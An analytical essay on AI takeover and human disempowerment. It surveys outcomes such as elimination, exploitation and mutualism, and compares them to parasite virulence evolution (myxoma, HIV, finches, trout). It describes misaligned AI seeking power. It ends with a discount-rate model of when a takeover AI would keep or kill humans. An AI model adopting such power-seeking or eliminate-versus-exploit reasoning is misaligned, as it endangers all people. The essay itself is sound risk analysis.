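# Human disempowerment without extinction: what the evolution of virulence suggests about AI takeover

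## What would it mean for humanity to lose power but survive?

Human disempowerment is the lasting loss of human control over humanity's collective future, whether or not humans survive. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence are mostly concerned with disempowerment by misaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with what their developers, or people in general, want. If such systems seized effectively all power over human affairs, that would be an AI takeover. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, does not count power that AIs obtain by paying for it in deals they largely honour.

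The case for expecting a takeover starts from the fact that money, computers, energy and political influence help with almost any goal. A system that pursues some goal competently therefore has a reason to acquire them, even if nobody built it to want power. The philosopher Bales (2024) sets out this reasoning in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*. He adds that AI systems may come to outperform people in many domains, outnumber them, and be embedded in armies and economies, which could let a takeover attempt succeed. Bales does not find the case decisive, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous".

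But suppose a takeover happened. Everyone might be dead afterwards, or they might not.

### Disempowerment is not extinction

Discussions of AI risk often don't distinguish disempowerment from extinction. One philosophical argument concludes that humanity will permanently lose power by 2100. Its premises are that by then humanity will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering it, that if people can build such AI, someone will, and that at least some of it will be misaligned. The argument also assumes that some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, because doing so is useful for a great many goals, and that an AI that is capable of it and tries will succeed. "Permanent disempowerment" here means any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, including extinction. Chimpanzees, by contrast, are disempowered but alive, and how they live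 depends on human plans over which they have almost no influence.

Every step of that argument could be true without anyone dying. The conclusion that humanity goes extinct needs a further premise about what the AI does with people once it has power, and that premise has much weaker support than the rest. The reasons for it are that killing everyone is a simple way to stop interference, that the things people need to survive have other uses, and that it is hard to see why an AI that does not rely on human labour would keep anyone alive. The qualification about labour is important because an AI that does rely on it has an obvious reason to keep people alive.

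*Levels of Doom*, an online essay, distinguishes disempowerment from extinction. It points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known proponent of the view that AI will kill everyone, frames his arguments around extinction, although many of them also apply to disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a surviving humanity that remains numerous and materially prosperous but has permanently lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. The loss is permanent only if people have no realistic means of regaining that influence. Redwood Research guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation, but puts the chance of literal extinction at only about 25%.

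Disempowerment can mean very different lives. Humanity would have lost power whether it lived comfortably on one per cent of the world's income or in permanent poverty under AI rule.

### Losing power slowly

Humanity could also lose power gradually, without anyone seizing it. In older accounts, AI systems take control rapidly, in one large event. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises the newer alternative, describes it as gradual disempowerment, in which AI keeps improving without interruption while human influence declines. The best-known version comes from Jan Kulveit and co-authors (2025). *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) summarises their argument: states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and automation ends that reliance. For example, a government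 funded by taxes from workers has to keep them reasonably healthy and content, but it would not have to if its taxes came from data centres. In this account, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" (Kulveit and co-authors, quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026).

No AI in this scenario has to plan anything, and each handover of power may look sensible to the people who make it. Much of this would fall outside Redwood Research's definition of a takeover, because people would have sold the power or given it away, but it would still be disempowerment. After a sudden takeover, some agent or group of agents would have to decide what to do with humans, whereas in the gradual case there may be no moment at which anyone decides.

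### Why AI's gain need not be humanity's loss

Bales argues that AI could gain power without humans losing it, because "power" can mean two things. Power-to is the capacity to do things, and several parties can gain it at once. A researcher who cures cancer gains a good deal of it through the resulting wealth, and the patients gain some through better health. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and only when it is illegitimate must one party's gain be another's loss. The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that resources help with nearly any goal. That reason concerns power-to, so it doesn't follow that humans would lose whatever power AI gains.

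To repair it, one has to show how AI gaining power would make humans lose theirs. Bales sees two ways this could happen. An AI might seek power over people, to use their labour or to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Or it might have no interest in controlling people, but take land, energy and materials they need as it pursues resources.

Controlling people benefits an AI only if its capabilities fall within a range that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker AI could not control people, and a stronger one would have little to gain from their labour and little to fear from their anger. Bales leaves open whether any such range exists. Even if it does, force may be a bad method, because war harms even the victor, humans could fight back with whatever AI systems they still control, and trade might get the same work done at less risk. Taking resources does not depend on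 the AI being in this range, but it does require what Bales, following others, calls broadly-scoped goals. These apply over long times and large scales, such as "make as much money as possible, for ever" rather than "advise on this trade within the next minute". An AI with only modest goals would probably leave most of the world's resources alone.

People can also lose power in one respect and keep it in another. Bales uses *domination* for cases where AI holds illegitimate power over people, even if it never uses that power; *incapacitation* for cases where people can no longer secure food, shelter and social ties or build a decent life; and *disenfranchisement* for cases where humanity has no influence on the shape of civilisation. In one of his scenarios, humans keep most of Earth and flourish there while AI systems fill the rest of the Milky Way. Those humans are disenfranchised but hardly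 incapacitated. Bales thinks that whether to call this disempowerment depends partly on how bad it is.

### What the AI might do with people

After a takeover the AI might eliminate humans, exploit them, neglect them, keep them out of care, or trade with them to mutual benefit.

Elimination is the outcome in which the AI kills all humans, on purpose or as a side effect. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In the one called Conquerors, the AI decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and deliberately gets rid of them by a method they don't understand. The AI could also kill everyone without having any view about humans, as in an example from Redwood Research where factories and power plants spread until the oceans boil.

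Exploitation means that an AI keeps humans alive because they are useful to it, but leaves them worse off than they would be without it. For example, an AI might control the world's power stations and chip factories but have too few robots to run them. It could then assign people to mines, repair crews and assembly lines, feed the districts that meet their quotas and cut off food to the ones that don't.

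Under neglect, the AI has no use for people and doesn't care about them. Its mines and data centres take the best land, and people farm what remains. If its industry accidentally poisons a river, nobody cleans it up. If the mines keep spreading, neglect eventually leads to elimination.

An AI might keep people alive because it values their wellbeing for its own sake. In Tegmark's Benevolent Dictator scenario, an AI runs society under strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. In his Protector God scenario, the AI intervenes so discreetly that many people doubt it exists. Even an AI that cared only a little might keep people alive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats it as likely that AIs will value human welfare at least slightly, and that people will live as well as a rather small share of resources allows.

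Trade that benefits both parties is called mutualism, a relationship in which each does better than it would without the other. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) lists what people and AI systems might exchange. People would get prediction, coordination and physical assistance, and AI systems would get data, energy, maintenance and legal permission to operate. For example, a town might maintain an AI's solar farm and in return receive better medicine than any human hospital ever offered.

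Exploitation is mostly absent from this literature. None of Tegmark's twelve scenarios has an AI living off human labour, and the only enslaved party in them is a superintelligence that humans confine. His Zookeeper scenario comes closest, with an AI that keeps some humans around who feel like zoo animals, but the AI might do this out of curiosity or a poor sort of care as easily as for gain. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* sorts the usual relations between power-seeking agents with conflicting goals into mutualism, conflict avoidance and indifference. It also leaves out exploitation, but its list covers only outcomes it classes as non-catastrophic.

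### Telling the outcomes apart

Exploitation differs from neglect in what the AI would lose if every human vanished overnight. An exploitative AI with too few robots to run its power stations would lose them, perhaps within weeks, whereas a neglectful AI would lose nothing and gain some farmland. An exploitative AI, unlike a neglectful one, therefore has to put some resources into keeping people alive, much as a farmer vaccinates cattle. On an ordinary day this could look like care, but an AI that wants only labour has no reason to feed people too old or ill to work, unless the workers would otherwise strike.

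Exploitation and mutualism are harder to separate, because both involve exchange and people may agree to both. Mohseni's game-theoretic study of whether humans and AI could stay on good terms distinguishes two useful benchmarks. The pre-AI baseline is how well off humans were before the AI existed. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Bargaining guarantees humans only their disagreement point, which is below the baseline if they would lose land, energy or lives when bargaining failed.

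A calculation with Mohseni's formula shows how large the gap can be. Humans receive a share *x* of all resources, and their payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything (*x* = 1) and *s* is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises *s* to 4 and that a breakdown in bargaining would leave humans with half their old payoff. A quarter of all resources would then make them as well off as they were before AI. Their disagreement point would be about 0.32, which they could match with a share of about 9.5%. Humans would therefore do better to accept any share between 9.5% and 25% than to let bargaining break down, but they would still be worse off than if the AI had never existed.

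So a relationship can be peaceful and consensual without being mutualistic. If the AI keeps people alive because they are useful and they end up below the baseline, the relationship is exploitation. If they end up above the baseline and the AI gains too, it is mutualism. Mohseni further distinguishes exchange mutualism, which would hold even if the AI cared nothing for people, from care mutualism, which depends on the AI caring about them. Care and mutualism can therefore overlap, but an AI might also care a little about people and still leave them worse off.

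Mohseni does not claim that the baseline is the right moral standard, and a standard of fair division would lead to different judgments about some outcomes. Treating humanity as a single party can also hide inequality, since the average could be above the baseline while a billion people are far below it. And the baseline measures only how well people live. They could be richer than ever and still have permanently lost control of their future.

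### The parasite's version of the question

A parasite is an organism that lives on or in another organism, its host, and gains at the host's expense. Tapeworms and the single-celled organisms that cause malaria are examples. Virulence is the harm that a parasite does to its host. In *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015) define it most generally as the loss of host fitness, roughly survival and reproduction, that infection causes. Most mathematical models use a narrower definition, the extra death rate among infected hosts. The term mutualism also comes from biology, as does Mohseni's benchmark of how each party would do without the other, but Mohseni measures the benefit in payoff rather than fitness.

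Some parasites do terrible damage to their hosts and others hardly any. This is puzzling because, as *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* points out, a parasite that kills its host loses a continuing source of transmission to new hosts. Biologists used to conclude that parasites would evolve towards harmlessness. *Death is overrated* recounts how that view lost ground and divides the puzzle into why pathogens harm their hosts at all and why they do not harm them more.

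Both halves still make sense with an AI as the parasite and humans as the host. An AI that benefits from human labour would lose that benefit by killing the labourers, which might be a reason to spare them. But it might still treat them badly, because it might get more out of them by working them harder, even if they wore out sooner. Parasites face a similar tradeoff, and how much harm it benefits them to do depends largely on how they reach their next host.

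## Why do some parasites kill their hosts while others spare them?

For most of the twentieth century, the usual answer was that only badly adapted parasites kill their hosts. The pathologist Theobald Smith proposed an influential version of this idea in the early 1900s. On this view, milder strains should replace deadlier ones until the parasite does no harm, because a host's death ends transmission. Biologists now call this the avirulence hypothesis. It implies that deadly diseases are new. Levin's *The Evolution and Maintenance of Virulence in Microparasites* describes the traditional view of virulence as "an artifact of recent associations between parasites and their hosts". According to *Reconciling Pasteur and Darwin to control infectious diseases*, Smith's own theory was more complex than the version that became famous.

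Some diseases do fit this pattern. Myxoma virus causes only a harmless skin swelling in its natural host, a South American forest rabbit called the tapeti, and biting insects carry the virus from the swelling to other rabbits. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* notes that textbooks have presented this pairing as the end point of evolution. Sooty mangabeys, a species of African monkey, carry a relative of HIV without any symptoms. But Kun, Hubai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* that this may be because the monkeys evolved to tolerate the virus, rather than because the virus became milder. Smallpox, by contrast, became deadlier over the centuries.

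Critics attacked the avirulence hypothesis from the 1940s, as *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* recounts, but it remained the conventional wisdom until the 1980s. At that time, Roy Anderson and Robert May were trying to explain data on myxoma virus, and Paul Ewald was trying to explain why insect-borne diseases are so severe. All three argued that harming the host can go together with spreading faster, in which case the mildest strain need not be the most successful.

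### Faster spread or longer infection

Biologists usually measure a parasite's success by R0, the number of new infections that one infected host causes in a wholly susceptible population. For a simple epidemic, Cressler and colleagues give it as

R0 = βS / (μ + ν + γ)

The top of the fraction is the number of new infections per day. *S* is the density of susceptible hosts, those that could still catch the disease. The transmission rate, β, is the rate at which an infected host meets any given susceptible one, multiplied by the chance that a meeting passes the parasite on.

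The bottom of the fraction is the rate at which infections end. The host may die of something unrelated (at rate μ), die of the infection (at rate ν, the virulence) or recover (at rate γ). If these rates add up to 0.2 per day, the average infection lasts 1/0.2 = 5 days. R0 is therefore the number of new infections per day multiplied by the average number of days an infection lasts.

A parasite has to multiply inside its host to infect others, and multiplying damages the host. The more virus there is in someone's blood or lungs, the more likely they are both to pass it on and to die. According to the trade-off hypothesis, parasites cannot spread faster without shortening the time in which they can spread. In the formula, this means that β rises with ν. If β, ν and γ were independent, the avirulence hypothesis would be correct, because lowering ν would lengthen the infection without changing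 β or γ, and R0 would be highest when ν was zero.

The level of harm that is best for the parasite depends on how steeply β rises with ν. Suppose that β is proportional to the square root of ν, so that a parasite must become four times as deadly to spread twice as fast, and that μ + γ is 0.1 per day. R0 is then proportional to √ν / (0.1 + ν). When ν rises by one per cent, the numerator rises by about half a per cent. The denominator rises by less than that while ν is below 0.1, because ν is then less than half of it, and by more once ν is above 0.1. So R0 peaks at ν = 0.1 per day.

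Suppose instead that β is proportional to ν, so that a parasite twice as deadly also spreads twice as fast. A one per cent rise in ν then raises the numerator of R0 by one per cent and the denominator by less, however large ν already is. R0 therefore keeps rising with virulence and never peaks.

The table compares the two cases, with βS set to 2√ν in one and 6.32ν in the other so that they agree at ν = 0.1.

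| Virulence ν (per day) | Average infection (days) | R0 if β ∝ √ν | R0 if β ∝ ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 6.3 |

In the square-root case, a parasite ten times milder than the optimum has the same R0 as one ten times deadlier than the optimum. Raising ν from 0.01 to 1 causes ten times as many new infections per day but makes the infection ten times shorter, so R0 is unchanged. In the proportional case, R0 keeps rising as ν increases, approaching a ceiling of about 6.3.

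A trade-off makes it worthwhile to spare the host only if the gains from doing more harm diminish. Ebert and Bull (2003), in *Challenging the trade-off model for the evolution of virulence*, complain that researchers have rarely mentioned this condition or supported it with data. A similar condition would apply to an AI that lived off human labour. Its reason to spare people would depend on whether a work regime that doubled the death rate also doubled daily output or raised it only slightly.

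The best level of virulence also depends on how long the infection would otherwise last, because a parasite loses little by killing a host that would soon have recovered or died of something else. In the square-root case, doubling μ + γ to 0.2 also doubles the best ν to 0.2. Virulence may itself slow recovery, because the immune system may take longer to clear a parasite that multiplies quickly. Anderson and May's original argument about myxoma virus relied on this effect. A deadlier strain lost infectious time when rabbits died but gained it when survivors recovered more slowly.

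R0 ignores how soon new infections happen, which limits its use as a measure of success. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* (Turner, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that a strain with a lower R0 can win if it spreads faster. For example, a strain that turns each case into two every five days will turn one case into 64 in 30 days, while a strain that turns each case into three every ten days will reach only 27.

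Which strain does best therefore depends on the stage of the epidemic. In the square-root example, cases grow at a daily rate of βS − (μ + ν + γ). At the start, when susceptible hosts (S) are plentiful, this rate is 0.09 for the strain with ν = 0.01, 0.43 for the strain with the highest R0, and 0.9 for the strain with ν = 1. The deadliest of the three spreads fastest, although its R0 is no higher than that of the mildest. As S falls, the strain with the highest R0 gains the advantage. Visher, Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*, accordingly expect selection early in an epidemic to favour fast transmission over keeping hosts alive.

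### When a dead host costs the parasite little

Some parasites, called obligate killers, can spread only by killing their hosts. They include the anthrax bacterium, many insect viruses, and *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that infects water fleas. Even they can kill too soon. Ben‐Ami (2017), in *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer*, recorded when each of 938 water fleas infected with *Pasteuria* died and counted the spores in its body. Fleas that died early contained few spores or none. The count rose among fleas that lived longer, levelled off or dipped slightly, and then rose again to its highest level among those that lived longest.

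*Pasteuria* would produce the most spores by killing its host, a water flea, as late as possible. But it releases all its spores at once, around the time the host dies, so a predator that eats the flea first can destroy them all. A parasite like this gains by keeping its host alive for a while, even though it must eventually kill it.

Other parasites can survive for a long time outside a host. If spores in the soil stay infectious for years, the parasite loses less when a host dies, so it might evolve to be deadlier. This idea is known as the Curse of the Pharaoh, after the death of Lord Carnarvon, who had entered Tutankhamun's tomb. In the first mathematical models, it held only while an epidemic was growing or shrinking. In later models, it also held in several other situations, including when a parasite spreads both directly and through the environment, or only after its host has died.

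The evidence for the Curse of the Pharaoh is mixed. Cressler and colleagues describe a comparison of 16 microbes that infect the human airways, in which those that survived longest outside the body also tended to kill more of the people they infected. Smallpox and tuberculosis were at the durable, deadly end, and the common-cold rhinovirus was at the other. But a comparison of 16 viruses that attack the gut bacterium *E. coli* found the opposite. *Variation in bacterial pathotype is consistent with the sit-and-wait hypothesis* gives one possible reason, which is that a microbe may have to divide its resources between exploiting its host and surviving outside it, although the bacteria in that study fitted the Curse of the Pharaoh. In a selection experiment, *Virulence Evolution* found that more virulent parasites survived less well outside the host. There is little other evidence, since a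 meta-analysis that Turner and colleagues cite found only eight suitable datasets.

Ewald made a similar argument about diseases that insects carry. Someone with a cold has to be well enough to meet people to spread it, but a mosquito can pick up malaria from a patient who cannot get out of bed. Formal models show that transmission by insects doesn't always lead to higher virulence, because the outcome depends on how the chance of transmission changes as the host gets sicker. Cressler and colleagues conclude that no simple prediction is likely to hold for insect-borne diseases.

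A parasite also loses little by killing its host if it has already spread by then. And a parasite may kill without gaining anything. Polio virus lives in the human gut, where it does no obvious harm, and more than 99% of infections cause no symptoms. People become ill when the virus gets into the blood and then the nervous system. Ebert and Bull point out that some diseases do their damage in tissues from which the parasite can't spread. Levin suggests that harm that doesn't help a parasite spread may be a side effect of traits that evolved for another purpose, or may come from short-sighted evolution, in which the strains that multiply fastest within one host take over even though multiplying fast makes them worse at reaching the next. Competition between strains inside a single host can also favour more harmful ones.

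### Myxoma virus and HIV

The most famous test of the theory began in Australia in 1950, when myxoma virus spread among European rabbits, a new host for the virus. Scientists were trying it out as a way to control the rabbits, which farmers considered a pest. The original strain killed an estimated 99.8% of the rabbits it infected. Over the following decades, Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected virus from the wild and tested it on laboratory rabbits of the same species, so that they could separate changes in the virus from changes in the wild rabbits.

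Within two years, slightly milder strains dominated, although people kept releasing the deadly one. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* explains that mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on a rabbit's skin, so a rabbit that survives longer infects more mosquitoes. But these milder strains still killed 90–99% of infected rabbits. Most of the attenuated strains that spread later killed 70–95%, according to *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*.

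The rabbits also evolved. Those with some genetic resistance survived and bred, which probably favoured deadlier strains again, since a virus that rabbits could clear quickly would have had little time to spread. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports tests on virus collected between 2012 and 2015. All the samples could kill laboratory rabbits quickly, in some cases with few of the usual signs of the disease. Bacteria had invaded the animals' organs without triggering an inflammatory response. The study suggests that suppressing inflammation in the skin lets the virus multiply there for longer, which helps it spread.

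The myxoma case fits the trade-off hypothesis well, but Ebert and Bull doubt that it proves much about ordinary diseases. People had chosen an exceptionally lethal strain and given it to a species that was not its natural host. When nearly every host dies, almost any change in virulence is a decrease. The case shows that a parasite can be too deadly for its own spread, but is weaker evidence that selection would fine-tune virulence within a more normal range.

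HIV provides a test in that range. Without treatment it kills almost everyone it infects, but how long it takes depends largely on the set-point viral load, the fairly stable amount of virus in the blood during the years before AIDS develops. *Phylogenetic estimation of the viral fitness landscape of HIV-1 set-point viral load* gives its range as 100 to one million copies per millilitre. Selection can act on this trait only if it is passed from one infection to the next, and it partly is. *Viral genetic variation accounts for a third of variability in HIV-1* studied 2,028 people in five European countries and attributed 31% of the variation in set-point viral load to the virus's genes.

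In *A transmission-virulence evolutionary trade-off explains attenuation of HIV-1 in Uganda* (2016), Blanquart, Grabowski and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off in one rural district. They followed 817 couples in which only one partner had HIV at first. The rate of transmission to the other partner rose from 0.019 per year at low viral loads to 0.14 per year at high ones. In 562 people whose approximate date of infection was known, the expected time to AIDS fell from 40 years to 5 over the same range. Multiplying the rate by the time gives about 0.76 transmissions at the low end and 0.70 at the high end. As in the square-root example, the virus spreads about equally well at both extremes and best at a viral load in between, which Blanquart and colleagues estimated at about 2,500 copies per millilitre.

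They also found that the typical viral load fell from about 30,000 copies in people infected in the late 1990s to about 9,000 in those infected from 2010 onwards, towards the predicted optimum. Earlier work using data from other places had predicted an optimum of about 33,000 copies, close to the median of about 28,000 that *An HIV Epidemic Model Based on Viral Load Dynamics* cites from a review of 57 studies.

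Trends in other countries differ. Kun and colleagues report that HIV's virulence rose in Italy, the United States and the Netherlands, and did not change in Switzerland. The theory allows for this, because it predicts that virulence will rise wherever it starts below the optimum. A rise or a fall is therefore weak evidence for the theory unless someone has worked out the optimum beforehand, as Blanquart and colleagues did.

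Ebert and Bull raised a more basic objection: people with HIV may pass it on mainly in the first months of infection, years before it kills them. Their deaths would then do little to reduce the virus's spread. But in the simulations in *An HIV Epidemic Model Based on Viral Load Dynamics*, only about 5% of transmissions came from people in their first three months of infection, and about 20% from people in their first year. If those figures are roughly right, the later years account for much of the virus's spread. Longley, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Attenuation of HIV severity by slightly deleterious mutations*, still count HIV among the few real diseases in which researchers have demonstrated the trade-off.

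### Finches, chickens and trout

Researchers can run infection experiments on animals that would be unethical in people. In North America, a bacterium called *Mycoplasma gallisepticum* jumped to house finches in about 1994. It makes their eyes swell, sometimes so badly that they can't see to feed or escape from predators, and it has probably killed millions. Bonneaud, Tardy and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen*, used 55 samples of the bacterium, collected over 20 years, to infect finches from Arizona, where the disease had never arrived and the birds had not evolved resistance to it. Each infected bird shared a cage with one healthy bird.

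The researchers checked the healthy birds for the bacterium every few days. They counted an infected bird as dead once it stopped trying to avoid a hand reaching in to catch it, because such a bird would be unlikely to survive in the wild. They calculated each sample's success by multiplying the transmission rate by the length of the infection. Samples that caused more swelling spread faster but had less time to spread, and those of intermediate virulence were the most successful.

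The result supports the central prediction of the theory but not its usual explanation, because more virulent samples did not produce more bacteria. Swelling may instead help the bacterium spread more directly, since it passes between birds in fluid from the eyes. Transmission rose in a straight line with swelling, but swelling is not the same as the death rate in the formula, so an intermediate optimum can still appear if a little more swelling shortens the infection by enough. Most samples were tested in only one bird, so the experiment is better evidence about the overall pattern than about any particular strain.

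Virulence in these finches still rose in the wild despite the optimum. Visher and colleagues report that milder strains spread across the continent first, apparently because infected birds could still move around, and that deadlier strains later replaced them. Virulence kept rising as the birds evolved resistance, much as it probably did in Australian rabbits.

Marek's disease, a viral infection of chickens, shows what can happen when deadly strains no longer kill their hosts before spreading. Farmers vaccinate against it, and the vaccine prevents illness but does not stop the virus from multiplying and spreading. Bonneaud and colleagues describe an experiment with five strains in which the two deadliest spread only from vaccinated chickens. These strains apparently killed unvaccinated chickens too quickly to spread. The vaccine therefore let strains survive that would otherwise have died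 out with the birds they infected.

*Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* (Wargo, Kurath and colleagues, 2021) found that killing the host barely reduced the transmission of a virus in rainbow trout. The researchers infected fish with different strains of the virus, which attacks the kidneys and spleen, using 20 fish for each treatment. The deadlier strain killed 85% of the fish in one experiment and the milder one 30%, compared with 65% and 25% in another. The researchers measured how much virus each fish released into the water over about a month to estimate how much it would spread.

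The fish released most of the virus in the first few days, 10 to 1,000 times as much as in the rest of the infection. They didn't start dying until about the fifth day, so their deaths only slightly reduced the total amount of virus released. The deadlier strains also lasted longer in the fish that survived, because those fish took longer to recover. Overall, the deadlier strains did better, and Wargo and colleagues found nothing that would stop virulence from increasing further.

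They then used a mathematical model to predict what would happen on a fish farm. When enough fish in a pond die, farmers often kill all the rest and disinfect the water. A deadly strain reaches that threshold sooner and then loses its living hosts too. In the model, the farmers' response was enough to give the milder strains the advantage, even though nothing in the virus's own biology put deadly strains at a disadvantage.

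This virus jumped from sockeye salmon to farmed rainbow trout in the late 1960s. To see how it had evolved since, Loeher, Kurath and colleagues (2025), in *Virulence evolution of a salmonid virus following a host jump*, thawed 16 samples frozen over the following decades and tested them on fish under the same conditions. Samples from the branch that had adapted to trout became deadlier over time, although the odds of death rose by an average of only 2.3% per year and the margin of error just reached zero. At a high dose in warm water, a sample from 1976 had an estimated 37% chance of killing a trout, compared with 97% for one from 2016. The older branch, which still infects salmon, showed no such trend. The trend in trout is the opposite of what happened at first in Australia's rabbits.

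### How far the theory generalises

Related parasites can differ greatly in how much harm they do. The bacterium *Bacillus cereus* gives people a day or two of mild nausea and diarrhoea, while its relative *Bacillus anthracis*, which causes anthrax, kills 90–100% of the people it infects if they go untreated, often within 48 hours. *Growth rate, transmission mode and virulence in human pathogens* (Leggett, Cornwallis and colleagues, 2017) compared 61 species that infect humans and found that the slower-growing ones killed a larger share of the people they infected, the opposite of what one might expect if harm results from multiplying quickly.

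Microbes that people inhale or that enter through wounds were also deadlier than those that people swallow. But the deadlier species were no more likely to cause symptoms that help them spread, such as coughing and diarrhoea. Leggett and colleagues do not think that their result refutes the trade-off hypothesis. They measured growth in the laboratory rather than in patients, and species differ in many ways that could hide a trade-off within each of them. A strain of tuberculosis might well gain from growing a little faster even though tuberculosis as a whole grows slowly. But the study does count against using the hypothesis to explain why one species is deadly and another isn't.

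The COVID-19 pandemic revived the old belief that viruses become milder as they adapt to people. Kun and colleagues found that the disease did not meet several assumptions behind the trade-off hypothesis. A higher viral load did not mean a higher risk of death, immunity did not last, and other animals could harbour the virus. Most importantly, death did not shorten how long people were infectious, so a deadlier strain would have lost hardly any transmission. Kun and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis can't predict which way the virus will evolve.

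By the time the Omicron variant appeared, most people had some immunity from vaccines or earlier infections, and treatments had improved. The milder illness it caused was therefore not clear evidence that the virus was becoming harmless, though many people took it that way. Loeher and colleagues point out that a fair test would compare the variants in people without immunity or treatment, which would be unethical to arrange.

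The best-supported part of the theory is the link between harm and spread within a single species. Kun and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Acevedo and co-authors, which found that strains that multiply faster tend to do more harm and transmit more easily. The evidence that these gains in transmission diminish is much weaker. The meta-analysis found signs of it, but they were not statistically significant. Only nine studies had measured the relationship between transmission and virulence directly, and that result was not significant either. This gap is serious because without diminishing gains there is no reason to expect an intermediate optimum.

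Researchers can look for the optimum without knowing the exact shape of the curve. Alizon and Michalakis (2015), in *Adaptive virulence evolution*, recommend measuring the parasite's overall success directly, as the finch experiment did. Visher and colleagues list seven parasites for which researchers have found a peak at intermediate virulence, including myxoma virus, HIV and the most dangerous malaria parasite. The list is enough to show that such optima exist, but not that they are typical. It also includes *Pasteuria*, but Ben‐Ami's larger analysis of that parasite found that the hosts that lived longest produced the most spores.

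Predictions about how virulence will change have been the least accurate. Ebert and Bull reviewed laboratory experiments and found that parasites often failed to evolve as expected, even where a trade-off clearly existed. Many of the successful predictions involved extreme contrasts, such as between parasites that could pass only from parent to offspring and parasites that spread freely between unrelated hosts. They therefore doubt that making a disease harder to catch would make it much milder.

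They are more hopeful about making harm useless to the parasite. The bacterium that causes diphtheria exists in a harmless form and a form that produces a toxin. The toxin inflames the throat, which probably helps the bacterium grow there and spread. The diphtheria vaccine makes people immune to the toxin rather than to the bacterium, so producing the toxin no longer helps the bacterium. The toxic form became rarer once vaccination was widespread and returned in the former Soviet Union when fewer people were vaccinated.

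## Does a theory about evolving parasites apply to an AI that plans?

Milder strains of myxoma virus took over in Australia through natural selection, because rabbits infected with them lived longer and had more time to spread the virus. An AI that kept people alive because they were useful would do so deliberately. The theory of virulence could still predict the AI's behaviour if planning and natural selection favoured the same behaviour, which depends on how well the parts of the theory match the AI's situation.

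### Matching the parts

The host could be a single person. In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025) imagine someone who asks a chatbot questions instead of finding things out directly, gets worse at finding things out, and so relies on the chatbot even more. They call this relationship parasitic because the chatbot gains information while the user loses an ability. They simulated the interaction as a game and measured how closely user and chatbot became linked, so their results don't show whether chatbots harm real users. If each user is a host, there are many hosts, and a chatbot that harmed its users badly might lose them to a less harmful one.

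After a takeover, the host would be humanity as a whole, so there would be no other host to infect. R0 would therefore be zero however the AI treated people.

Transmission doesn't match well either. A parasite's offspring have to reach new hosts, but an AI's copies go onto computers. An AI could make a million copies and still have the same host. The closest counterpart to the transmission rate is what the AI gets from people each year, such as labour or electricity.

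It is also unclear what counts as one AI. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that copies of a model share infrastructure and weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), so a single fault can affect all of them at once. Bacteria of the same strain live in many hosts and mostly die separately, so losing one host rarely ends the strain.

The infectious period has a better counterpart, the time during which the AI can benefit from people. That time could end if the people die, a rival AI takes them over, or robots replace them. It could also end in a successful revolt, which resembles recovery because the host survives and the parasite doesn't.

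Virulence is the easiest part of the theory to apply to an AI, as the extra death rate that AI rule causes. But a parasite often can't multiply without damaging its host, while an AI could look for ways to get the same work from people with less damage, for example by giving human miners dust masks. It could also make people miserable without shortening their lives, which the death rate would not measure.

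The most serious flaw in the comparison is that AIs have not gone through the selection that made some parasites restrained. Those parasites evolved restraint because harsher strains left fewer descendants across many hosts. No AIs have lost out to gentler rivals after destroying one human population after another, so the parasites' restraint is no reason to expect an AI to have an instinct for sparing people. But unlike a virus, an AI could work out beforehand what it would lose by killing them.

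### When a planner would keep people

Suppose people provide the AI with a value *v* each year, and it expects to lose *c* each year to their upkeep and to damage from sabotage or revolt. Killing them would bring a one-time gain *G*, such as their land and an end to the threat they pose, minus what the AI would lose in the process. The AI also has a discount rate *r*, which measures how much less it values a gain for each year it has to wait. At 5%, receiving 105 next year is worth 100 now.

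A net value of *v* − *c* every year for ever is worth (*v* − *c*)/*r* today. The AI therefore does better to keep people if

(*v* − *c*) / *r* > *G*

For example, let *v* be 10, *c* be 4 and *G* be 100. At a discount rate of 5%, people are worth 6/0.05 = 120 to the AI, which is more than *G*, so it keeps them. At 10% they are worth 60, which is less than *G*, so it removes them. The break-even rate is 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show that two AIs could get the same benefit from people and make opposite choices because their discount rates differ.

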